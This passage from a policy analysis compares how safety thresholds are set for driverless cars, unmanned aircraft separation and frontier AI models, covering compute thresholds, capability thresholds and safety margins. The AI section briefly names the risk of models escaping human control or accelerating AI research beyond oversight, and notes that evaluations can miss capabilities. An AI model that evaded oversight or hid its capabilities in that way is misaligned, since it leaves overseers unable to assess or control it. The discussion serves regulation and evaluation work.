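These differences are far too large to be due to chance, so the remaining doubts concern the benchmark and what the crashes represent.

#### How far the benchmark could be wrong

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police records and mileage in the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts its own crashes from the reports that American regulators require after even minor contact. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human rate to compensate.

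The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Even if the police had recorded every human injury crash, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury and airbag crashes, so those comparisons are probably conservative.

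Most of these studies come from Waymo or its partners, so an outside analysis is especially useful. Jang cites a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, which found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. This confirms a large reduction, though the figure includes crashes without injuries.

Empty cars are harder to allow for. About half of the driverless crashes that Jang examined involved a car with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Among crashes above a certain severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human ones. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. The injuries avoided because cars were empty are real, but they are not evidence of better driving, and a fleet that carried passengers more often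 would avoid fewer injuries this way. Jang warns that trips with passengers may also differ from empty trips in route, time and speed.

Rear-end collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and they have fallen by only 48%. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is 1. Driverless cars could still be contributing to the crashes in which they are hit if they brake abruptly. Jang saw no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact, but did not measure braking directly.

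Jang's figures include other operators, but the crash-rate comparisons all cover Waymo, on the kinds of road it has chosen. Most other operators don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

#### Why deaths remain uncertain

Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so a 95% reduction in the total does not establish a 95% reduction in deaths. Suppose six of the 58 crashes expected from human drivers would have been fatal. The reduction in fatal crashes could then range from 50%, if all three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, to 100%, if none were.

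The total distance is also slightly too short for Kalra and Paddock's test. At the national fatality rate they used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would show little more than that Waymo's cars are no worse than average. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

That national average is also a poor comparison. It includes freeways, which Waymo's benchmark leaves out, and country roads, which are rare in its service area. The fatality rate on city streets may be quite different. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised similar concerns, since the cars drive on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Software changes during those years would weaken the evidence further.

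The record falls even further short of the EU's figure. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours, a little over a third of the 30 million needed. The large reduction in serious crashes makes a large reduction in deaths likely, since the two often have the same causes. But the reduction in deaths is only inferred, and a rare failure at high speed could kill several people without having appeared in the injury statistics first.

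### When the average improves but some people are worse off

The comparisons so far test for a *positive risk balance*, meaning that automated driving causes less harm overall than human driving. ISO/TR 4804, an international technical report on automated vehicles, suggests demonstrating this before launch. The EU regulation similarly defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users, compared with a manually driven vehicle in similar service.

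Philip Koopman, one of the engineers who examined the inputs to the following-distance formula, objects that a better average can hide a transfer of risk from some people to others. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year. If automated cars killed 20 occupants and 55 pedestrians, total deaths would fall by a quarter, but pedestrians' risk would rise by more than a third. Pedestrians would have had no say in the change and gained little from it.

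In HSE's terms, a regulator who looks only at utility would accept the automated cars, while one concerned with equity would also ask what happens to pedestrians. The average still matters, since 25 fewer people die, but Koopman's objection means that a regulator needs a second criterion, which limits the increase in risk for any group.

Waymo's figures show no transfer of risk between the main groups of road users. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Smaller groups are much harder to check. If one injury crash in 1,000 involved a person in a wheelchair, human drivers would have had about one such crash over Waymo's distance. Even zero such crashes for Waymo would not rule out, at 95% confidence, that the risk to wheelchair users had more than doubled.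 For such groups, a developer has to rely on tests that deliberately include them.

A positive risk balance also depends on which human drivers the regulator chooses for comparison. Accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so an automated car could cause fewer deaths than the average driver and still be more dangerous than a sober and attentive one. Regulation 157 uses a careful driver as its standard, while the footnote in the EU regulation starts from accident data for all drivers.

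### The global regulation of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an Agence France-Presse report, explains that countries voted on two identical sets of rules, one under each of two older agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved vehicle in all of them. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Rules under that agreement take effect only through each country's own regulatory process, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

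The secretary of the UN working party behind the proposal told Agence France-Presse that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote, but the named official's estimate is the better evidence. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists the version under the 1958 agreement as UN Regulation 185.

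Manufacturers will have to submit their safety management to an audit, show that their tests and simulations are credible, monitor their vehicles in service and provide evidence that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The vehicles must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 157 uses the same phrase, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance in which the competent and careful driver is a general concept, with no prescribed model. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for differences between countries. They could combine several approaches, and none is presumed to be better than the others.

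This flexibility makes sense for vehicles that will drive both in city traffic and on motorways, because no single reaction time could describe good driving in both. But manufacturers also have to defend constants that regulators used to supply. If a manufacturer adopts the first driver model from Regulation 157, an assessor can ask why its cars should be held to the standard of a modelled driver that crashed in three cut-ins where real drivers avoided a collision.

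## Minimum separation for unmanned aircraft

American pilots must watch for other aircraft and pass "well clear" of them, a duty as vague as that of the competent and careful driver. In *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, Rorie, Monk and colleagues describe "well clear" as a subjective judgement that pilots make by looking out of the window. An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board to look, so it needs a *detect-and-avoid system*, which combines sensors with software that finds a way round other traffic. The software cannot work without a definition of "well clear" in feet and seconds.

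In *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011) proposed a way to calculate a minimum separation for unmanned aircraft. They suggested that an aircraft stops being well clear of another at the point where the risk of collision becomes unacceptable. Researchers can estimate that risk at every distance, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

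### From radar recordings to a risk

The three researchers worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had built an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they come near each other. The model used a year of radar recordings from the continental United States and covered aircraft under visual flight rules, whose pilots are responsible for keeping their own distance. *em overview*, the documentation for the laboratory's models, describes the ones for crewed aircraft as Bayesian networks, which store how the probability of one quantity depends on others, such as how often aircraft turn at a given height and speed. Researchers can use these networks to generate as many realistic flights as they need.

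The simulation had four steps:

1. Generate two flights, and start the second aircraft on the edge of a cylinder around the first, with a radius of 3 nautical miles and a height of 2,000 feet.
2. Let both aircraft fly on without reacting to each other.
3. Record each relative position they pass through, and whether they later have a *near mid-air collision*, coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.
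4. For each relative position, calculate the share of encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision.

Ten million simulated pairs of flights gave a 10% risk of collision with an aircraft 4,000 feet directly ahead at the same altitude. This overstates the actual danger because real pilots would avoid many of these collisions. Weibel and colleagues deliberately left avoidance out to find the point at which a pilot should start avoiding the other aircraft.

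### The adopted limits

In 2015 an American expert panel used this approach to define "well clear" for large unmanned aircraft, the size of a business jet or bigger. *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* (Serres, 2019) gives the values, which RTCA adopted in its standard. An aircraft violates the limits if it is within 450 feet of another aircraft vertically, is on course to pass within 4,000 feet of it horizontally, and is about 35 seconds or less from their closest approach. The panel required the risk of a near mid-air collision after a violation to be below 5%, and under its definition the risk was 2.2%.

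The definition is stricter than the 5% target required, largely because the panel did not want unmanned aircraft to repeatedly trigger the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. At the altitude that Weibel and colleagues simulated, TCAS issues this instruction 25 seconds before the closest approach, so a limit of 35 seconds leaves a 10-second margin.

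The vertical limit was harder to reconcile with TCAS, which reacts to aircraft that will cross within 600 feet. Aircraft under visual flight rules routinely fly 500 feet above or below those under instrument rules, so a 600-foot limit would have classed normal spacing as a violation. A 450-foot limit permits this spacing but results in some unnecessary TCAS alerts.

Many light aircraft have no TCAS, and some carry no transponder, the radio device that makes an aircraft visible to such systems. For encounters with aircraft without transponders, RTCA's committee later chose a cylinder of 2,200 feet by 450 feet, with no time limit. The original definition had required a radar weighing more than 50 pounds, which medium-sized unmanned aircraft typically could not carry.

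For small drones, which weigh up to 55 pounds, the expert panel chose 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, again without a time limit. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported these values in *safe separation defined*, though they still had to be validated at the time. *Well-Clear Recommendation for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Based on Unmitigated Collision Risk* (Weinert, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) presents the research behind the recommendation. "Unmitigated" means that, as in the earlier simulations, neither aircraft tries to avoid the other.

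A rough calculation shows how the limits relate to the risk. Suppose that both aircraft fly straight and level, and that all sideways distances and height differences are equally likely. If the limits are R feet horizontally and h feet vertically, the chance that a violation leads to a near mid-air collision is

P = (500/R) × (100/h)

| Unmanned aircraft and traffic | Horizontal limit | Time limit | Vertical limit | Rough risk |
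|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, any traffic | 4,000 ft | 35 s | 450 ft | 2.8% |
| Large or medium, traffic without a transponder | 2,200 ft | none | 450 ft | 5.1% |
| Small, crewed aircraft | 2,000 ft | none | 250 ft | 10% |

The formula ignores the time limit, but for large aircraft it comes close to the simulated 2.2%. The 10% figure for small drones is less reliable, since low-flying aircraft often climb, descend and turn. Still, that figure suggests that the smaller vertical limit matters much more than the 200 feet taken off the horizontal one. Small drones normally stay below 400 feet. With a vertical limit of 450 feet, a drone at 400 feet could violate the limits with an aircraft passing at 850 feet.

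### Halving the acceptable risk

In Weibel and colleagues' results, halving the acceptable risk roughly doubled the required distance ahead. The risk was 10% for an aircraft 4,000 feet ahead and fell to 5% at about 8,000 feet. The 5% boundary also extended about 3,000 feet to each side and behind.

The rough formula gives a similar answer for the cylinder of 2,200 by 450 feet. To halve the risk, R × h has to double. Regulators could widen the cylinder to 4,400 feet, which would quadruple the airspace inside it. They could instead raise the vertical limit to 900 feet, which would only double the airspace but would put many aircraft flying at their normal altitudes in violation.

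It is not clear why 5% is the right target. Weibel and colleagues used it because it was the lowest risk they could compute. Even with ten million encounters, there were too few at each position to locate the 1% boundary in the horizontal plane. They wanted further analysis to set the threshold as part of an overall limit on collisions. Four years later, the panel required a risk below 5%. It may have had its own reasons, but the match suggests that the computing limits of 2011 may have influenced the standard.

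How often aircraft collide depends on how often they violate the limits as well as on the 5% risk. If an unmanned aircraft violated them once every 10,000 hours and nobody reacted, a 5% risk would mean one near mid-air collision every 200,000 hours. With one violation every 1,000 hours, it would be one every 20,000 hours.

Detect-and-avoid systems make the exact size of the volume less important. Serres compared the definition for large aircraft with four smaller candidates, including the 2,200-foot cylinder, in a million simulated encounters with aircraft that had no transponder. The system reduced near mid-air collisions to between 1.6% and 2.8% of the number without it, and the differences between the definitions were not statistically significant.

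These results assume perfect sensors and a remote pilot who always follows the guidance, three seconds after deciding to act. After the 737 MAX accidents, an assessor would want evidence for the three-second delay. A drone flying at 100 knots and a light aircraft approaching head-on at 150 knots cross the 35-second limit about 2.5 nautical miles apart, so a sensor with a range of 2 miles would detect the other aircraft too late. When Serres limited the sensors to that range, the largest definition performed much worse, while the 2,200-foot cylinder was hardly affected.

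The simulated software also multiplied the horizontal limit by about 1.519, as a margin, before deciding whether to alert the pilot. Multiplying 4,000 feet by 1.519 gives 6,076 feet, or one nautical mile, so the factor was probably chosen to produce that round number rather than measured. The simulations then applied the same factor to other limits, where the result is not a round number.

### The size of a near miss

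All these risks depend on what counts as a near mid-air collision. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, trace the 500-by-100-foot cylinder to a 1983 safety study of TCAS. People who had worked on the system's early development told them that the main consideration was the size of the aircraft that would carry TCAS, and a minor one was the rounding of altimeter readings.

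Earlier studies defined a near miss by other horizontal distances. A 1970 paper used 250 feet, and a 1973 simulation tried values from about 300 to 1,500 feet. In the rough formula, risk is proportional to this distance. Using 250 feet instead of 500 would lower the calculated risk for the 2,200-foot cylinder to about 2.5% and let a cylinder half as wide meet the 5% target, without changing how dangerous the traffic is.

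Researchers count near misses because real collisions are too rare to study, even in simulations. They generally assume that crewed aircraft have at least ten near misses for every collision, so a 5% risk of a near miss would mean at most a 0.5% risk of a collision. This ratio cannot be the same for all aircraft, because two airliners with 200-foot wingspans are far more likely to collide after coming within 500 feet of each other than two drones with wingspans of 15 feet or less.

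Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues consider the cylinder too large for encounters between small drones and propose smaller ones. They keep the historical one-in-ten assumption as an upper limit on the chance of a collision and look for the smallest volumes consistent with it. This fits the volume to the size of the aircraft, but the one-in-ten ratio remains a convention. Mosaic ATM's *Demonstration and Validation of RID DAA*, a report for the FAA, makes recommendations for a separate "small well clear" between drones, a term it describes as not yet adopted.

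### Radar separation by consensus

Air traffic controllers use much older limits. Thompson (1997), in *Terminal Area Separation Standards*, looked for the origin of the rule that keeps aircraft on radar at least 3 nautical miles apart, or 5 if they are far from the antenna. He relied largely on research by Rockman, who had read the early manuals and spoken to people who helped introduce radar control.

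An early manual for the first control tower with radar, in Indianapolis, required controllers to keep aircraft at least 3 miles to the side of others in a holding pattern. In 1949 or 1950 the Civil Aeronautics Administration and the industry agreed on 3 miles as a general horizontal minimum, apparently by consensus among the users of Washington's National Airport. The 5-mile rule for aircraft more than 40 miles from the radar appeared in a 1953 manual. More distant aircraft showed up as wider marks on the screen, which almost certainly influenced the choice.

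Thompson found no specific analysis behind either number. He quotes an unpublished FAA study from the early 1970s: "no rationale exists for the broadband radar minima". He concludes that the minima reflected the accuracy of radar, the size of the marks on the screen, and the confidence of controllers and pilots. They also seem to allow for human reaction time, though nobody recorded how much.

The consensus also did not account for wake vortices, the strong swirls of air that a large aircraft leaves behind its wings. Until 1970 controllers used 3 miles behind aircraft of every size. Concern about the new Boeing 747 then led to an interim minimum of 10 miles behind it, based on analysis, and within about a month experiments had supported a reduction to 5. Weibel and colleagues' calculation also leaves out wake vortices, and they say a complete definition of "well clear" would have to include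 them.

In the late 1980s, regulators reduced the 3-mile minimum to 2.5 miles for certain aircraft on final approach at approved airports, this time with a supporting analysis. The general rule has barely changed, and the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* still sets a minimum of 3 miles for aircraft less than 40 miles from a single standard radar and 5 miles beyond that.

Decades of use suggest that these distances are sufficient, as with the 1.5 factor for aircraft structures. But without the original rationale, engineers who develop a better sensor can't tell how much it could reduce the distances. They could work this out if they knew, for example, that 1 mile of the 3 allowed for radar error. Thompson and Flavin (2006), in *Surveillance Accuracy Requirements in Support of Separation Services*, point out that the standards are written in terms of particular kinds of radar, and call for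 a fundamental change in how regulators approve systems that work differently. International guidance allows engineers to show that a new system performs as well as an accepted one. They then don't need the original rationale, but they keep a margin that nobody has measured.

The "well clear" limits are easier to revise because the calculation behind them is documented. When TCAS was no longer a concern, researchers could repeat the simulation without it and justify a smaller volume.

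### Past traffic and the proposed drone rule

The simulations rely on future aircraft flying like those in the recordings. In their 2011 study, Weibel and colleagues also used records of existing aircraft to simulate the unmanned aircraft's flights, although an unmanned aircraft may cruise more slowly or climb faster. They warned that the results might not apply if new airspace rules changed how aircraft behave. Like the constants researchers fitted to recorded road traffic, the results depend on the conditions in which the data were collected.

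Radar recordings are little help for drone deliveries and inspections because these have hardly begun. *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) instead describes how to generate small-drone flights from open-source geographic data. This is reasonable if drones will follow mapped features such as power lines, but the generated flights are still predictions.

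The error could be large if drones and crewed aircraft use the same routes. The rough formula assumes that sideways distances are spread evenly, so that 23% of the aircraft entering the 2,200-foot cylinder pass within 500 feet horizontally. If drones and crewed aircraft followed the same power line and that share rose to 50%, the risk would rise from about 5% to 11%, even if the limits and the definition of a near miss didn't change.

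New rules may soon change the traffic itself. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a framework, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would remove the need for case-by-case waivers (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). The proposed right-of-way rules were contentious enough that the FAA reopened comments on them, and on detect-and-avoid requirements, until 11 February 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, four days before it was due, the final rule was still under White House review (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

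The FAA proposed to give drones the right of way in many situations over aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Those are largely the aircraft for which RTCA's committee chose the 2,200-foot cylinder. Under such a rule, the pilot of the other aircraft would often have to keep well clear by looking out of the window for a drone that may be only a few feet across. The simulations with a working detect-and-avoid system would provide little evidence about the safety of those encounters, because they model the unmanned aircraft as the one that moves out of the way.

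## Capability and compute thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Governments and developers worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or could escape human control. Researchers used records of real aircraft encounters to simulate millions more, but they have no such records for these events, so few thresholds in this field are levels of risk. Most instead trigger some action, as when a law imposes duties on a developer that has used a certain amount of computing power to train a model, or a developer tightens its safeguards when a model can do certain dangerous things.

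### What the compute thresholds trigger

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

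The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

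The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The law therefore allows errors in either direction to be corrected, but only if someone notices them.

The American figure is ten times higher. In 2023 Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, share the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave, and describe how they protected the models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put 10²⁶ into state law. California requires developers above the threshold to publish information about new models and report critical safety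 incidents. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

### Why 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the EU threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training one at this scale costs tens of millions of euros. In the Act's preamble, *Recital 111* (European Commission) describes compute as one approximation for a model's capabilities and 10²⁵ as an initial threshold that should change with technology. These reasons support using compute and choosing a high number, but they do not favour 10²⁵ over 3 × 10²⁵.

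Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification for either the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ or the American threshold of 10²⁶ in the policies that used them. The numbers do make sense relative to the models of the time. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, one model available in the EU had officially crossed 10²⁵, and estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4. No model had officially reached 10²⁶. European legislators had set their threshold at the level of the leading models and the American government just above them, but neither had evidence that models become dangerous at those levels.

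The Commission gives a fuller derivation for a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. This is roughly the compute that developers use to train a model with one billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, on a large dataset. But the one billion is a round number from the Act's preamble, so the threshold still depends on a number that was chosen rather than measured.

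### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of how dangerous they are. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and many capabilities are useful to criminals as well as legitimate users. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. More compute also costs more, so a compute threshold mostly exempts small companies. Capabilities and user numbers are worse initial filters because nobody can measure them before the model exists.

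Regulators use similar filters elsewhere. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. A platform with 44 million users may well be just as harmful, but a user count is easy to check and helps regulators decide where to look first.

Hooker doubts that the connection between compute and danger is strong enough even for this. Small models have improved so quickly that they often outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, each with less than 5% of the larger model's parameters. Better data and training methods account for much of this improvement. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but these harms already occur in models trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

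The comparisons are weaker evidence against compute than they first appear. Parameter count is only part of compute, since a developer can train a small model on much more text. Most of the comparisons are also between newer and older models, so they show that the capability a given amount of compute produces changes over time, not that compute is a poor guide to the strongest models of any one year. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects what the thresholds are for. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, which is why they don't want it to determine the final safeguards.

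When a threshold serves as a filter, false alarms are easier to tolerate than misses. A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold has to evaluate it and can then ask for an exemption, but the law may never require anyone to examine a dangerous model that stays below. This is a reason to set the threshold lower than the best guess of where danger begins. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a buffer of about a factor of ten to account for improvements made after the main training run. Studies they cite estimate that these improvements are equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, so the buffer would cover only the lower part of that range.

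#### Compute that the threshold leaves out

Developers can also improve a model's answers by spending more compute when someone uses it, such as by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the training compute threshold might become as powerful this way as one above it. This has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute. A regulator cannot simply add this compute to the training compute, because the amount spent on an answer depends on the user, and the same model could then be below the threshold in one company and above it in another.

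*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes two further gaps. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets comparable capabilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes ways to close such gaps, but concedes that legislators rely on compute mainly because it is easy to apply.

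### When the threshold should move

Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it increases tenfold every 20 months, so a threshold set at the frontier today will soon be well below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

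Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on which models it is meant to cover. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would then need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to cover every model that could be as dangerous as the leading models of 2023, but raise it to cover only the leading models of 2026.

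The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the compute threshold. Hooker similarly proposes replacing the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would select the same share of models whether all of them were harmless or most were dangerous.

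European governments have argued about the EU's compute threshold for more than a year. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A Commission spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The first point is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it or add other criteria.

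The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July, but the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still contains the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review.

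### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

Developers have mostly based their own thresholds on what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists three frameworks in which such thresholds trigger stronger security and deployment controls: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. An assessor has to distinguish between the harm a threshold is meant to prevent, the capability used as a proxy for that harm, and the test result taken to show that a model has the capability.

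OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines severe harm most explicitly, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing such harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

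OpenAI chose the death toll, but did not calculate the capability from it. To say how many deaths its High level would prevent, OpenAI would have to know how many novices might try to make a weapon and how many would succeed with the model's help. No particular test score puts a model at either level. An internal group of safety advisers weighs the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

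Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. Its threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the rate of progress because of AI. The concern is that models could speed up the development of more powerful models until people can no longer oversee it. Applying this threshold requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, even though doubling sounds more measurable than "meaningful help". Suppose a laboratory's progress rises from 1 unit a year to 2.4. AI has doubled the rate if new staff and extra processors would have raised it to 1.2 anyway, but has increased it by only half if they would have raised it to 1.6. The laboratory cannot observe how much progress it would have made without AI, so whether it has crossed the threshold depends on the rate it assumes.

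Google DeepMind defines *critical capability levels* at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. It sets the alert thresholds for its early-warning tests below these levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before reaching one. The margin between the two has to cover any capability the model gains before the next round of tests.

### Deciding that a model has crossed

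*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that risk thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same decision about a model. This is difficult when the evidence comes from small trials. Suppose a developer asks 40 volunteers without specialist training to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, 20 using the model and 20 using only the internet. Nine succeed with the model and five without it, a difference of 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −9 to 49 points. If the developer had decided that a difference of 30 points would be dangerous, the trial could neither show that the model had crossed the threshold nor rule it out.

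The decision then depends on the burden of proof. A developer who acts only on proof of danger would release this model with its ordinary safeguards, while one who acts unless the tests rule danger out would strengthen them.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had reached Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4 had improved so much on the relevant tests that the company could no longer do so. The safeguards strengthened protection against theft of the model and placed stricter limits on dangerous uses. Anthropic described the decision as precautionary and provisional. It ruled out the next level up for Opus 4 and left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary safeguards.

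This was a conservative use of the threshold, since a mistake would have meant some unnecessary security and a few refused questions. But it means the model's safeguards are not evidence that it had the dangerous capability. Counting such decisions to measure how fast AI is becoming dangerous would partly measure how cautious developers were. The same rule is harder to follow at higher levels, where the safeguards are more burdensome and developers have more reason to ask for proof.

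Tests can underestimate what a model can do. People who want to misuse it may have months to find effective instructions, connect it to other software or fine-tune it, while evaluators may have a few weeks. A low score is therefore better evidence of safety if evaluators can show they tried as hard as a capable attacker would.

### Margins in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025, addresses this problem. The code is voluntary, but following it is the main way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

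Developers who sign the code have to define in advance when they would accept a systemic risk. For most purposes they do this with *risk tiers*, which must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers. Developers also have to explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead if it isn't.

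The code also requires a safety margin. Its size has to reflect three kinds of uncertainty:

- the model or its uses may change after the assessment, for example because someone finds a way to make it more capable
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because evaluators failed to bring out everything the model can do
- the safeguards may not work as well as expected, for example because users get round them

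The code gives no number for the margin, whereas aircraft designers all have to use the same 1.5. A developer therefore has to calculate or argue for its own. Suppose that a model would be dangerous at a score of 60 on some test. The developer repeats the test every six months, expects better software tools to add up to 2 points a month in between, and thinks its evaluators may miss 5 points. It then needs a margin of

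6 × 2 + 5 = 17 points

and has to act at a score of 43. An assessor can check the 2 points a month against the progress of earlier models, and the 5 points against what other evaluators got out of the same model. The score of 60 is much harder to check, because it stands for the point at which real people could cause real harm. A margin on the wrong test would protect nobody.

Leaving the size of the margin open is reasonable while the tests are changing fast. A common safety factor chosen now might stay in use after the reasons for it no longer apply, as several factors for spacecraft did. But two developers with equally capable models could choose margins of 5 and 25 points and both claim to follow the code. Regulators would have to compare the developers' reasons to tell which was being careful.

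### Working back from an acceptable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using risk thresholds to give capability thresholds a firmer basis. A *risk threshold* defines how much risk is too much, which in the terms used for aircraft systems makes it a target. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they were free to define them by capability, and most did.

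Koessler and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a *risk model*, which traces the ways in which a model's capabilities could lead to harm.
3. Use it to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make those the capability thresholds.
4. Use it again to find safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit.

The developer would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in its decisions, because capabilities are easier to test than risks.

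An invented example shows how the derivation works and what it depends on. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly probability of a certain kind of attack by at most 1 in 1,000. Experts estimate that 100 people a year attempt it, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The yearly probability is then about 1 in 10,000. If all of them use the model and it multiplies each person's chance by k, the probability rises by

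100 × 10⁻⁶ × (k − 1)

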